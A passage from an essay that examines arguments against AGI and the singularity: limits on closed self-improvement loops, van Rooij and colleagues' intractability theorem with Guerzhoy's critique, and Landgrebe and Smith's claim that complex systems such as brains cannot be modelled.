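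A little outside data can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues withdraw, as too strong, the claim that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed level. The share can shrink towards zero if the cumulative correction is large enough. Suppose, ignoring sampling error, that outside data makes up a half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. After 99 updates only a hundredth of the model's original error is left, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

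A model can be corrected without human writing. When a program learns chess by playing against itself, the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, however highly the model rated it, and a clock can show whether a rewritten program runs faster. These systems generate nearly all their own data, but they are not closed in the relevant sense, because something independent of the model separates better attempts from worse ones.

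Zenil and colleagues make a broader exception for what they call symbolic model synthesis, in which a system builds explicit models, such as equations, programs or causal theories, works out their consequences and tests them. A neural network could do this without a separate symbolic component. In their experiments, a system that learned from its own evidence became perfectly consistent with that evidence but no better on external tests, while one that received independently verified observations kept improving. Zenil and colleagues say that the developers of Fable and Astra, the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, have adopted such methods, so these systems are "no longer purely statistical". The argument thus counts against one route to a singularity that the leading developers are not relying on.

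### How closed real AI development is

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, systems at the leading AI companies increasingly automate parts of their own development. This makes development more autonomous without cutting it off from outside information and resources, since a machine that needed no human help could still read instruments, run experiments and buy faster computers.

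Loops that depend on a model's own judgement tend to stall. In Self-Refine, a method cited by Zhang and colleagues, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, but this stops helping after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models without external feedback often make their answers worse when they revise them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, does better, but it uses external benchmarks to decide which changes to keep. These results support Zenil's account of closed loops, but they also show that developers can get round the problem by adding an external test.

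Finding a suitable test is harder when the aim is general intelligence. A fixed score is enough for chess, but a machine meant to improve at everything may also have to improve its tests, and it could make them easier without becoming more capable. A second model may not provide an independent check either. Zenil and colleagues compared the errors that 26 language models made in predicting sequences of digits. One component of the errors was more similar within model families than between them, with average correlations of 0.47 and 0.29, though they describe this finding as exploratory. Physical experiments are harder to manipulate. Whether a new battery holds its charge doesn't depend on what the machine that designed it predicted, but someone or something has to build the battery and wait for the result.

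## The claim that learning human-level thought from data is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal proof that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but needs resources that grow beyond any practical bound as the situations become more complex. The limits on closed systems do not apply to machines that learn from the outside world, and AI developers have an enormous supply of recorded human behaviour to train them on. But according to the paper, even a perfect and endless record would not be enough to produce a human-level mind.

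Lucas, Penrose and Bringsjord deny that a computer could do everything a human mind does, but van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, and much of their paper defends it as a way to understand the mind. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers wrote programs to develop theories of how people think. Today, some psychologists treat commercial AI systems as models of human thought, or propose using them instead of human participants in experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues think this distorts the science. They blame "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. If nobody can feasibly build one, makeism fails, and the AI systems that seem human are only "decoys".

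They recommend doing the theory on paper instead. For example, if a theory of memory implies that people constantly solve an intractable problem, something is wrong with the theory, and researchers can find that out without building anything. Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij had already applied these methods to cognitive science itself, by modelling the task of inferring mental processes from behaviour as a computational problem. The recommendation could be good advice to psychologists whether or not the theorem applies to real AI.

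### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI on human behaviour under unrealistically favourable conditions. The data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant material, and Ingenia can use any learning method at no cost, including methods not yet invented. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

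The formal version, AI-by-Learning, uses the following symbols:

- s is a situation and b is a behaviour. Both are strings of zeros and ones, with n digits for a situation and m for a behaviour.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. |B| and |Bₛ| are the numbers of behaviours in each.
- D is the probability distribution that generates pairs of situations and behaviours. Dₙ is D for situations of length n.
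- A is an algorithm that responds to each situation s with a behaviour A(s). L_A is a program for A, in a language that can express at least simple neural networks.
- K is the maximum length of the program, which represents the computer memory available.
- δ(n) and ε(n) are "non-negligible" quantities. They may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

Ingenia receives K and can draw samples from D. The task is to find a program L_A, no longer than K, whose algorithm satisfies this condition with probability at least δ(n) over the luck of the sampling:

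Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for s drawn from Dₙ

The left side is the probability that A passes, meaning that it does something a human might do in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour passes. Suppose that m is 10, so there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and that a human might do 8 of them in any given situation. Random behaviour then passes about 0.78 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², an algorithm that passes about 0.79 per cent of the time is good enough. If δ(n) is also 1/n², Ingenia needs to find such an algorithm in only one of every 10,000 attempts.

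The "Ingenia Theorem" is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning, where "tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem holds even if every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding a suitable program.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by reduction. They show that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for a problem already known to be hard. For example, anyone who can square numbers quickly can also multiply quickly, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. So if there were no fast way to multiply, there would be no fast way to square either.

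The known hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a number k and samples (x, y), in which x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. The aim is to predict y from x. The solver also receives a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k is always right: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. Every program M of size at most k is barely better than a coin toss: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

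In this formula, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n) above. With δ = ½ and n = 10,000, the last term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. The solver must decide which case holds. This can be hard even though the cases are so far apart, because the solver doesn't have the perfect program and may not be able to find it.

The proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses a method for AI-by-Learning to answer this question:

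1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in a tractable amount of time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour in it, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so random behaviour passes half the time.
3. Run the learning method many times. Each run yields a candidate program of size at most k.
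4. Test every candidate on fresh samples and keep the best one.
5. If the best candidate is clearly right more than half the time, answer "case 1". If not, answer "case 2".

In case 2, no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than a coin toss, so no candidate will pass the test except by chance. In case 1, the learning method sometimes finds a program that does better. Suppose it succeeds in one run out of 100, and the programs it finds in those runs are right 51 per cent of the time. The chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent, and a test on a million fresh samples easily distinguishes 51 per cent from 50. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. If no fast procedure can do that, no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.

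Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, using a reduction that involves random choices. This settled a question that had been open for three decades. The problem's intractability therefore depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast programs can solve with random choices and a small chance of error. This assumption implies that P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both as widely believed but unproven. They are probably the safest assumptions in the argument.

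The hard instances provide enough data to rule out bad programs. If programs can be at most 1,000 bits long, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. A program that does no better than a coin toss would get 1,100 samples in a row right with probability of about 1/2¹¹⁰⁰, so 1,100 samples would almost certainly rule out every such program. But nobody has time to try 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as an astronomical amount of time, but their proof supports only the claim about time.

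They conclude from the theorem that real AI systems, which come from tractable procedures or from longer ones stopped early, must fail even Ingenia's low standard and be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a tractable way to make and assemble the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole. They consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind within the next few decades.

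### Two meanings of D

The problem statement defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, later published in the original paper's journal, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Guerzhoy identifies this switch as the proof's central flaw. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on other distributions, in which case the procedure for solving Perfect-vs-Chance fails at the third step.

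The proof works if the learning method must succeed on every distribution, which is the condition stated in the paper's appendix. But the theorem is then about learning arbitrary functions from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that, under standard assumptions, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. A conclusion about AI requires the further premise that human behaviour is one of the functions that are infeasible to learn.

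Guerzhoy compares the missing step to a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for formulas whose clauses have only two terms each, so a formula isn't necessarily hard just because it is an instance of SAT.

Guerzhoy also gives a reductio ad absurdum. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks have been learning to classify successfully since 2012. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet labels throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. In case someone answers that this task really is intractable and the networks got lucky, Guerzhoy adds a simpler one, which is to learn whether the average brightness of an image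 is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this is intractable too.

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks, which have a fixed set of problems, from open-ended human abilities such as language and perception. Their proof does not rely on open-endedness, though they could use this distinction to object that ImageNet is a poor comparison. Perfect-vs-Chance has inputs of a fixed length and two possible answers, which makes it narrower than ImageNet.

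Ingenia's low standard creates a further problem. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are strings of 12 characters, at 8 bits each. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ such strings and nearly all are gibberish, so a random string is almost never a human answer. A program that always replies "I don't know" does far better, because people often say that, and it would satisfy the formal condition without any training. The standard is difficult to meet for some distributions but trivial to meet for this ordinary human behaviour, and it is hard to believe that modern language models fail it.

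Van Rooij has stressed that the distributions in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a computer can efficiently generate samples from all of them. This counts in the theorem's favour, because if no efficient process could produce the hard distributions, and human brains are efficient processes, the theorem would have no bearing on brains. But the restriction still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Guerzhoy notes that it even allows ones in which people regularly produce ungrammatical strings.

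### A light with secret wiring

Learning from data depends on structure in what is being learned. Suppose 20 switches control a light, so there are 1,048,576 possible settings. If the light can depend on the switches in any way, observing it at half of these settings reveals nothing about the other half. For every rule that fits the observations and turns the light on at some new setting, another rule fits just as well and turns it off. Averaged over all possible rules, every prediction method is right exactly half the time on unobserved settings. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

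Now suppose the light follows a parity rule, meaning it is on whenever an odd number of the switches in some secret set are up. With four switches, four observations are enough to find the set. Let a₁ be 1 if switch 1 is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and define a₂, a₃ and a₄ the same way for the other switches.

| Switches that are up | Light | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on | a₁ + a₂ is odd |
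| 2 and 3 | on | a₂ + a₃ is odd |
| 2 and 4 | off | a₂ + a₄ is even |
| 1, 2 and 3 | off | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ is even |

The first and last rows together imply that a₃ is 1. The second row then gives a₂ = 0, the first gives a₁ = 1, and the third gives a₄ = 0. The secret set is therefore switches 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, does the same thing for any number of switches. 100 switches have about 10³⁰ possible sets, but a laptop can find the right one almost immediately from slightly more than 100 random observations.

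The same problem defeats other methods. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error. The blog post *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a proof that no method of this kind can learn parity rules in a tractable amount of time. This is because any wrong set, even one that differs from the right set by one switch, gives the right answer at exactly half of all settings. A learner that is nearly right therefore scores no better than one that is far from right, and has no direction in which to improve.

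Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some rules over others. Gaussian elimination considers only parity rules, so it is excellent here but useless for most other purposes.

Parity rules also matter for the Ingenia Theorem, because the perfect programs in Hirahara's proof compute them. He points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data, but that determining whether a program of the permitted size can express such a rule is NP-hard. Any parity rule for n switches can be written in about n bits, one for each switch. If K is any larger than that, Gaussian elimination solves these instances. They are hard only when the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. AI developers are in the opposite position, since a large language model takes up far more memory than any text it processes at one time.

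This gap would be difficult to close with NP-hardness alone. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes formal barriers that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found to proving that learning is NP-hard, although its own result gets round them. Another way to close the gap is to assume that secure encryption exists. Such encryption requires functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and a program that learned to predict every such function from examples would break the encryption. On that assumption, learning arbitrary efficient programs is intractable even without a limit on size. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore prove a stronger theorem about arbitrary distributions, but they would still need to show that human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher.

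### Obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He also allows that someone may find a better proof of intractability, but he sees three obstacles to one.

Mathematicians cannot prove anything about the distribution of human behaviour until someone defines it, and nobody has a rigorous definition of "human-like". Varied data can still have structure. A record of human chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and natural images have a layered structure that random arrays of pixels lack. A proof therefore cannot assume that human behaviour is almost arbitrary just because people vary. Similarly, predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, yet AlphaFold does it well for the proteins found in nature. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes this to natural proteins belonging to a few thousand families and bearing little resemblance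 to the worst cases. Human behaviour may or may not be as orderly, but a proof of intractability would have to show that it isn't.

A second approach is to look for some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. With pen and paper, people can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps any algorithm. They can even encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the result. As Guerzhoy says, this failure is not interesting, since other people cannot predict the result either. Learning an algorithm may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps of the calculation, and if they include computer code for the algorithm, the AI could run the code. This repair would also have to change the definition of success, because Ingenia's standard averages over all situations. An AI that failed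 completely at 1 per cent of them could still pass by doing well on the rest.

Inductive bias is the remaining obstacle to proving intractability, and it may be the most serious. Convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, are much easier to train on photographs than methods without this preference. Another bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy grants that engineers may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that they can't.

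Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists and that Ingenia may use any method. One such method ignores the data and prints that program. It solves the problem instantly for human behaviour, though it fails for almost every other distribution. So if a theorem grants that a good enough program exists, it can't show that a single distribution is intractable for all methods. A repaired theorem would have to show that no method works for every distribution that human behaviour might have, as far as the engineers know. The range of those distributions depends on how much the engineers already know about people, which the present theorem leaves out.

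### Other routes to capable machines

Even a successful repair would apply only to learning from samples of human behaviour. Ingenia can choose any method, but the only input is a random selection of things people do. A detailed brain scan or a theory of how brains work would be an additional input. Experiments can also make a hard problem easy. Someone who can set the 100 switches can raise them one at a time and find the secret set in 100 trials, without solving any equations.

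The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem and calls the creation of systems with human-like or human-level cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable". Guerzhoy replies that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. This is a good argument against the broad claim, with two reservations. First, as Guerzhoy mentions, we could only find ourselves on a planet where the unlikely event had happened. Second, we can't infer from a single success, after billions of years, how the time required grows with the difficulty of the task. The argument doesn't affect the narrower theorem, because evolution did not learn from a record of human behaviour.

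The theorem applies even less to superintelligence. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without having to predict what a human player would do. Ingenia's standard is resemblance to people, so outperforming them does not count as success. If an AI multiplied two 100-digit numbers in a second, or wrote a correct proof that no human would have thought of, this would be a mistake under the formula, because the behaviour would not be in Bₛ. A company that wants a machine to design better batteries, or better machines, has no reason to use this standard.

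## The claim that complex systems such as brains cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program would behave like a human, but argue that finding it would take too long. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that even unlimited computing power would not help, because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a human being. They kept the core of the argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it against objections in October 2026. Landgrebe founded an AI company, and both expect software for narrow tasks to become more useful. But they hold that no machine will ever match the general abilities of a person, or even of a crow.

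Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but deny that anyone can use those laws to work out what a brain will do. They believe that the universe consists of elementary particles, that four fundamental forces govern all their interactions, and that conscious people are among the results. They call this position "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. Their argument does not depend on a soul or, unlike Penrose's, on undiscovered physics.

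### From the brain to the singularity

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book, reduces the argument to eight steps:

1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build predictive models of complex systems.
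5. So nobody can engineer a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a human's.
6. So AGI is impossible.
7. So an AGI with greater powers than a human's is impossible too.
8. So the singularity is impossible.

The first four lines are premises. Landgrebe and Smith add that engineers can emulate a system only if they have a model that predicts its behaviour, so emulating the brain would require such a model. The third premise implies that if emulation fails, every other way of building an AGI fails too.

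In the book, the last step has its own argument. A singularity would require a machine that can build a more intelligent machine. At least at first, the argument goes, such a machine would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to pursue very complicated goals, and only an AGI could do that. This argument is weak even if AGI is impossible, because the people who build AI systems already want better ones, and a machine that could design them would not have to persuade anybody. It therefore does not refute Chalmers's point that a system well below the human level might start an intelligence explosion if it were good at improving itself.

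### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They count every computer as a logic system. The book gives complex systems seven features, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains roughly as follows:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear |
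| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several fundamental forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
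| Chaos | Small differences at the start can lead to large ones later |

Simon accepts that the weather and the stock market are complex in this full sense. He is less sure about the brain, because neuroscientists disagree about how much chaos a healthy brain contains.

Chaos alone puts severe limits on forecasting. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the useful forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate by only twenty. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean this when they write that approximate models of complex systems "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes the remark to suggest that complete modelling is a problem in NP, but that seems to be a mistake, because an error that grows exponentially over time is different from a computing time that grows exponentially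 with the size of a problem.

### Non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith rest the formal part of their case on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories. In symbols, with n steps:

(f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)) / n → E[f] as n grows

Here x is the starting state, T is the rule that moves the system forward by one step, and f is whatever we choose to measure. E[f] is the average of f over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

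A fair coin is ergodic. One person who tosses it a million times gets about half heads, and so do a million people who toss it once each. Suppose instead that someone picks at random between two biased coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin forever. The average over all possible histories is still 50 per cent heads, but each history tends to either 80 or 20 per cent, so this process is non-ergodic.

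Landgrebe and Smith use an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Typical wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round, a fall of about 5 per cent.

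If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,150 because a few players become extremely rich, but the typical player will have 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent will have more than they started with, since that takes at least 56 wins.

The gamble shows that an average over many people can badly mislead any one of them. But the few lines of arithmetic above are enough to model it, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled. An observer who recorded the multipliers instead of the players' wealth would soon notice that they are always 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often, and could work out the rest. Similarly, someone who watched 100 tosses of the secretly chosen coin would almost certainly know which coin it was.

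Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this, warning that the gamble is a simple case and that its regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then a system is impossible to model because it lacks regular patterns, and non-ergodicity alone is not enough.

### Learning from a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith also apply the point to machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is small. They use that figure to estimate its average error in future use, which is reasonable if the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. If the distribution has changed, a small error in training doesn't guarantee a small error in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the distribution will always have changed and no sample of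 human behaviour is adequate. In the book they apply this argument to conversation, where speakers keep creating new contexts.

Non-ergodicity, however, is different from a changing distribution. If a program learns from thousands of histories of the two biased coins, the next history will come from the same distribution, even though the process is non-ergodic. Conversely, a program that has seen only winter weather will do badly in summer, even if the same seasons recur forever and a long enough record would have covered them all.

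The other difficulty is that a model can work without a guarantee that it will. Newton's laws fitted the motions of planets and moons, and they also work for spacecraft, which did not exist in his time. A model can keep working when circumstances change if it has captured something that stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the stronger claim that human life contains too few stable patterns for any learner to cope. They concede that language models have learned the patterns needed to produce mostly correct syntax. They are "confident" that no system could learn enough of the other patterns to stay reliable as the world changes, but the mathematics of training does not settle this.

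### What a neural network can represent

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved around 1990. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, there is a neural network with a single hidden layer whose output stays within that tolerance of the function for every input in the set. The network's units can use any continuous response function that is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, it seems to follow that a large enough network could produce it.

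For example, suppose each hidden unit outputs zero up to some threshold and rises in a straight line after it. A network can add up such units to produce any curve made of straight segments, with one unit for each segment. Five equal segments can stay within 0.01 of the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, and fifty can stay within 0.0001.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and conclude that the capacity to represent a function is not the limiting factor. But they point out that the theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists, and does not guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find it. This is correct. For example, a small network can represent the parity rules that gradient descent fails to learn.

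They also object that the theorem covers only a bounded set of inputs, whereas new situations keep arising. For example, outside the range from 0 to 1, the five-segment network continues its last straight line, so at x = 10 it gives 17.2 instead of the correct 100. The restriction matters less for the senses, because an eye responds to a limited range of light and a person has a limited number of nerve fibres. All the inputs of a human lifetime therefore fit into a bounded set. But most of that set will be missing from any training data, so this objection reduces to the previous one about learning.

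Their remaining objection is that the theorem presupposes a stable function, which a non-ergodic system may not have. People do answer the same question differently on different days. But the function's input could include everything that has happened to the person so far, and its output could be a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. Landgrebe and Smith think that brains obey fixed laws of physics, so they have no obvious reason to deny that such a function exists, though they can still deny that anyone could find it.

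### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

A different objection to Landgrebe and Smith bypasses learning. It uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, Deutsch's conjecture that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, one finds the state of an isolated system at time t by applying the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) to its starting state. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of all the parts, and ħ is a constant of nature.
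3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this process.
4. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody has proved this conjecture. In the second edition of their book, they also argue that modern physics does not support it, because physicists' models of nature are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealized settings. If they are right, the argument for simulation loses a premise, but that would not make AGI impossible.

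Their more important reply is that the simulation would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this. Writing down one number for each particle, at a trillion numbers a second, would take about three million years, and a quantum state generally requires far more numbers than that.

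This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever copy a particular brain atom by atom, but intelligence does not seem to depend on such detail. The quantum state of a brain changes constantly, and blood carries matter into and out of it with every heartbeat, yet a person's intelligence stays about the same from one hour to the next. Some details clearly do matter. Landgrebe and Smith note that intoxication and brain disease impair thinking by disturbing only part of the system. Neuroscientists would have to find out which details a simulation could leave out, since this can't be determined from the number of particles in a brain.

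They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a human life is also a single history, and people are intelligent without being able to predict their environment in this sense. If a simulated brain responded to information from the world as the original would, it would be equally intelligent, at least when we measure intelligence by behaviour.

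### No known model and no possible model

Rapaport thinks the book conflates two claims about complex systems. The first, which he calls the Epistemic Cannot, is that no mathematical methods for modelling them are currently known. The second, the Logical Cannot, is that no such methods could exist. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but give evidence only for the Epistemic Cannot.

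Landgrebe and Smith intend the stronger claim. They say that by "impossible" they mainly mean mathematically impossible, and they are confident that their arguments will apply to any new types of model. One of their examples is an algorithm that solves the halting problem. Turing could rule out every possible program, including those nobody had thought of, because he had an exact definition of a program. But nobody has a comparable definition of an adequate model, and Landgrebe and Smith do not derive a contradiction from the assumption that a complex system has one.

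Their other example of mathematical impossibility, an analytical solution of the n-body problem, weakens their argument. No general formula of the usual kind gives the future positions of three or more bodies that attract one another, so engineers use computers to calculate the motion in many small steps. Simon mentions two recent NASA missions, DART, which deliberately hit an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back material from another. These successes show that accurate prediction doesn't always require an exact solution, though they don't prove that a brain can be modelled, since space is a much simpler environment than a brain.

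The argument also depends on how "complex" is defined. Rapaport notes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. Under that definition, premise 4 is automatically true, but premise 2 assumes that nobody can model the brain, which the argument was meant to prove. If "complex" instead means having the seven features in the table, scientists can investigate whether the brain has them. But premise 4 then needs a proof that no system with those features has a good enough model, and listing the features does not prove this.

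Landgrebe and Smith offer the judgement of experts rather than a proof. They say that modelling complex systems would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come. In the University at Buffalo's announcement, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith says that they do not expect it either. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

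The experts' failure is still evidence. When many able people have worked on a problem for generations and have no promising approach, it is reasonable not to expect a solution soon. That forecast may well be right about exact models of turbulence, but it is not a proof of impossibility. Although Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, no known law rules out models of the brain as the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because every one would violate one of those laws, such as the conservation of energy, not because inventors have failed to build them.

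By October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith were describing the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". They also doubted that humans could create the necessary mathematics, either unaided or with algorithms they develop. This doubt concerns human mathematicians and their tools, so a model could exist even if they never find it.

### Building without a model of the brain

Even a proof that nobody can model the brain would not establish the third premise, that emulation is the only route to human-level intelligence. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. He distinguishes emulating a person, which means producing the same behaviour by the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means producing the same behaviour by any means. Many AI researchers want only to simulate. They also don't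 have to match any particular person, because people differ in intelligence and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

Landgrebe and Smith consider other strategies in the book and reject them. They argue largely that every AI program is a computable mathematical model, so AI has the same limits as mathematical modelling. This argument uses the word "model" in two senses. A chess program is a mathematical object but not a model of a chess player's brain, and it wins without predicting what happens in one. Similarly, an engineer could discover a program that reasons well without having equations for how people reason.

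Engineers also build things whose behaviour they can't fully analyse. Rapaport points out that the book gives steam engines as an example of such systems. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

### How accurate a model has to be

Rapaport's last main criticism of the book is that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much precision. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that kind of reliability. Rapaport suggests that a better test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of the cars' accidents are of a new kind.

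Landgrebe and Smith sometimes ask for less than perfection. They define an AGI as a system that equals human intelligence or copes with the world about as adequately as people do. They also ask for models that are "adequate and synoptic", which Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes to mean accurate enough to be reliable for their purpose. This standard is sensible, but it makes the impossibility harder to prove. A proof would have to establish how much accuracy human-level performance requires and show that every possible model falls short of it, not just that no model can be exact.

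Rapaport adds that incompleteness may be an advantage in a model. A model that included everything would be too slow and cluttered to use, so thinking depends on leaving things out. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know that hot air rises, but knowing the position of every molecule would only be a distraction.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) says that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But a forecast can be good enough to act on, and Rapaport argues that an emulation of something that consists of information can be the real thing. Although a computer that simulates rain does not make anyone wet, one that simulates a person doing long division produces an actual answer. If much of intelligence is like long division in this respect, a partial emulation could do real intellectual work.

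Simon also distinguishes predicting a particular system from modelling a type of system, using hurricanes as an example. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Predicting a particular person would be like predicting when that hurricane will reach land, and someone who hoped to live on as a digital copy might need that much detail. Building an AGI is more like modelling hurricanes in general, because it requires a new intelligent system, not a replica of an existing one. Simon adds that the type to reproduce is "system that has human-level intelligence", not "system that is as complex as humans".

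Superintelligence may require even less resemblance if it only means exceeding people at the things that confer power. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machine learning can outperform people in settings with definite rules, such as Go. Rapaport remarks that an AGI that failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world".

### People live in the same world

The argument has a second half, which concerns the environment. *In Our Own Image* (2024), which introduces a symposium on the book, describes human intelligence in Landgrebe and Smith's account as something that develops "from a complex world and for a complex world". A machine would have to cope with this world too. Simon reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

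1. Our environment contains fully complex systems, and people cope with them.
2. A machine could cope with them only by modelling them adequately.
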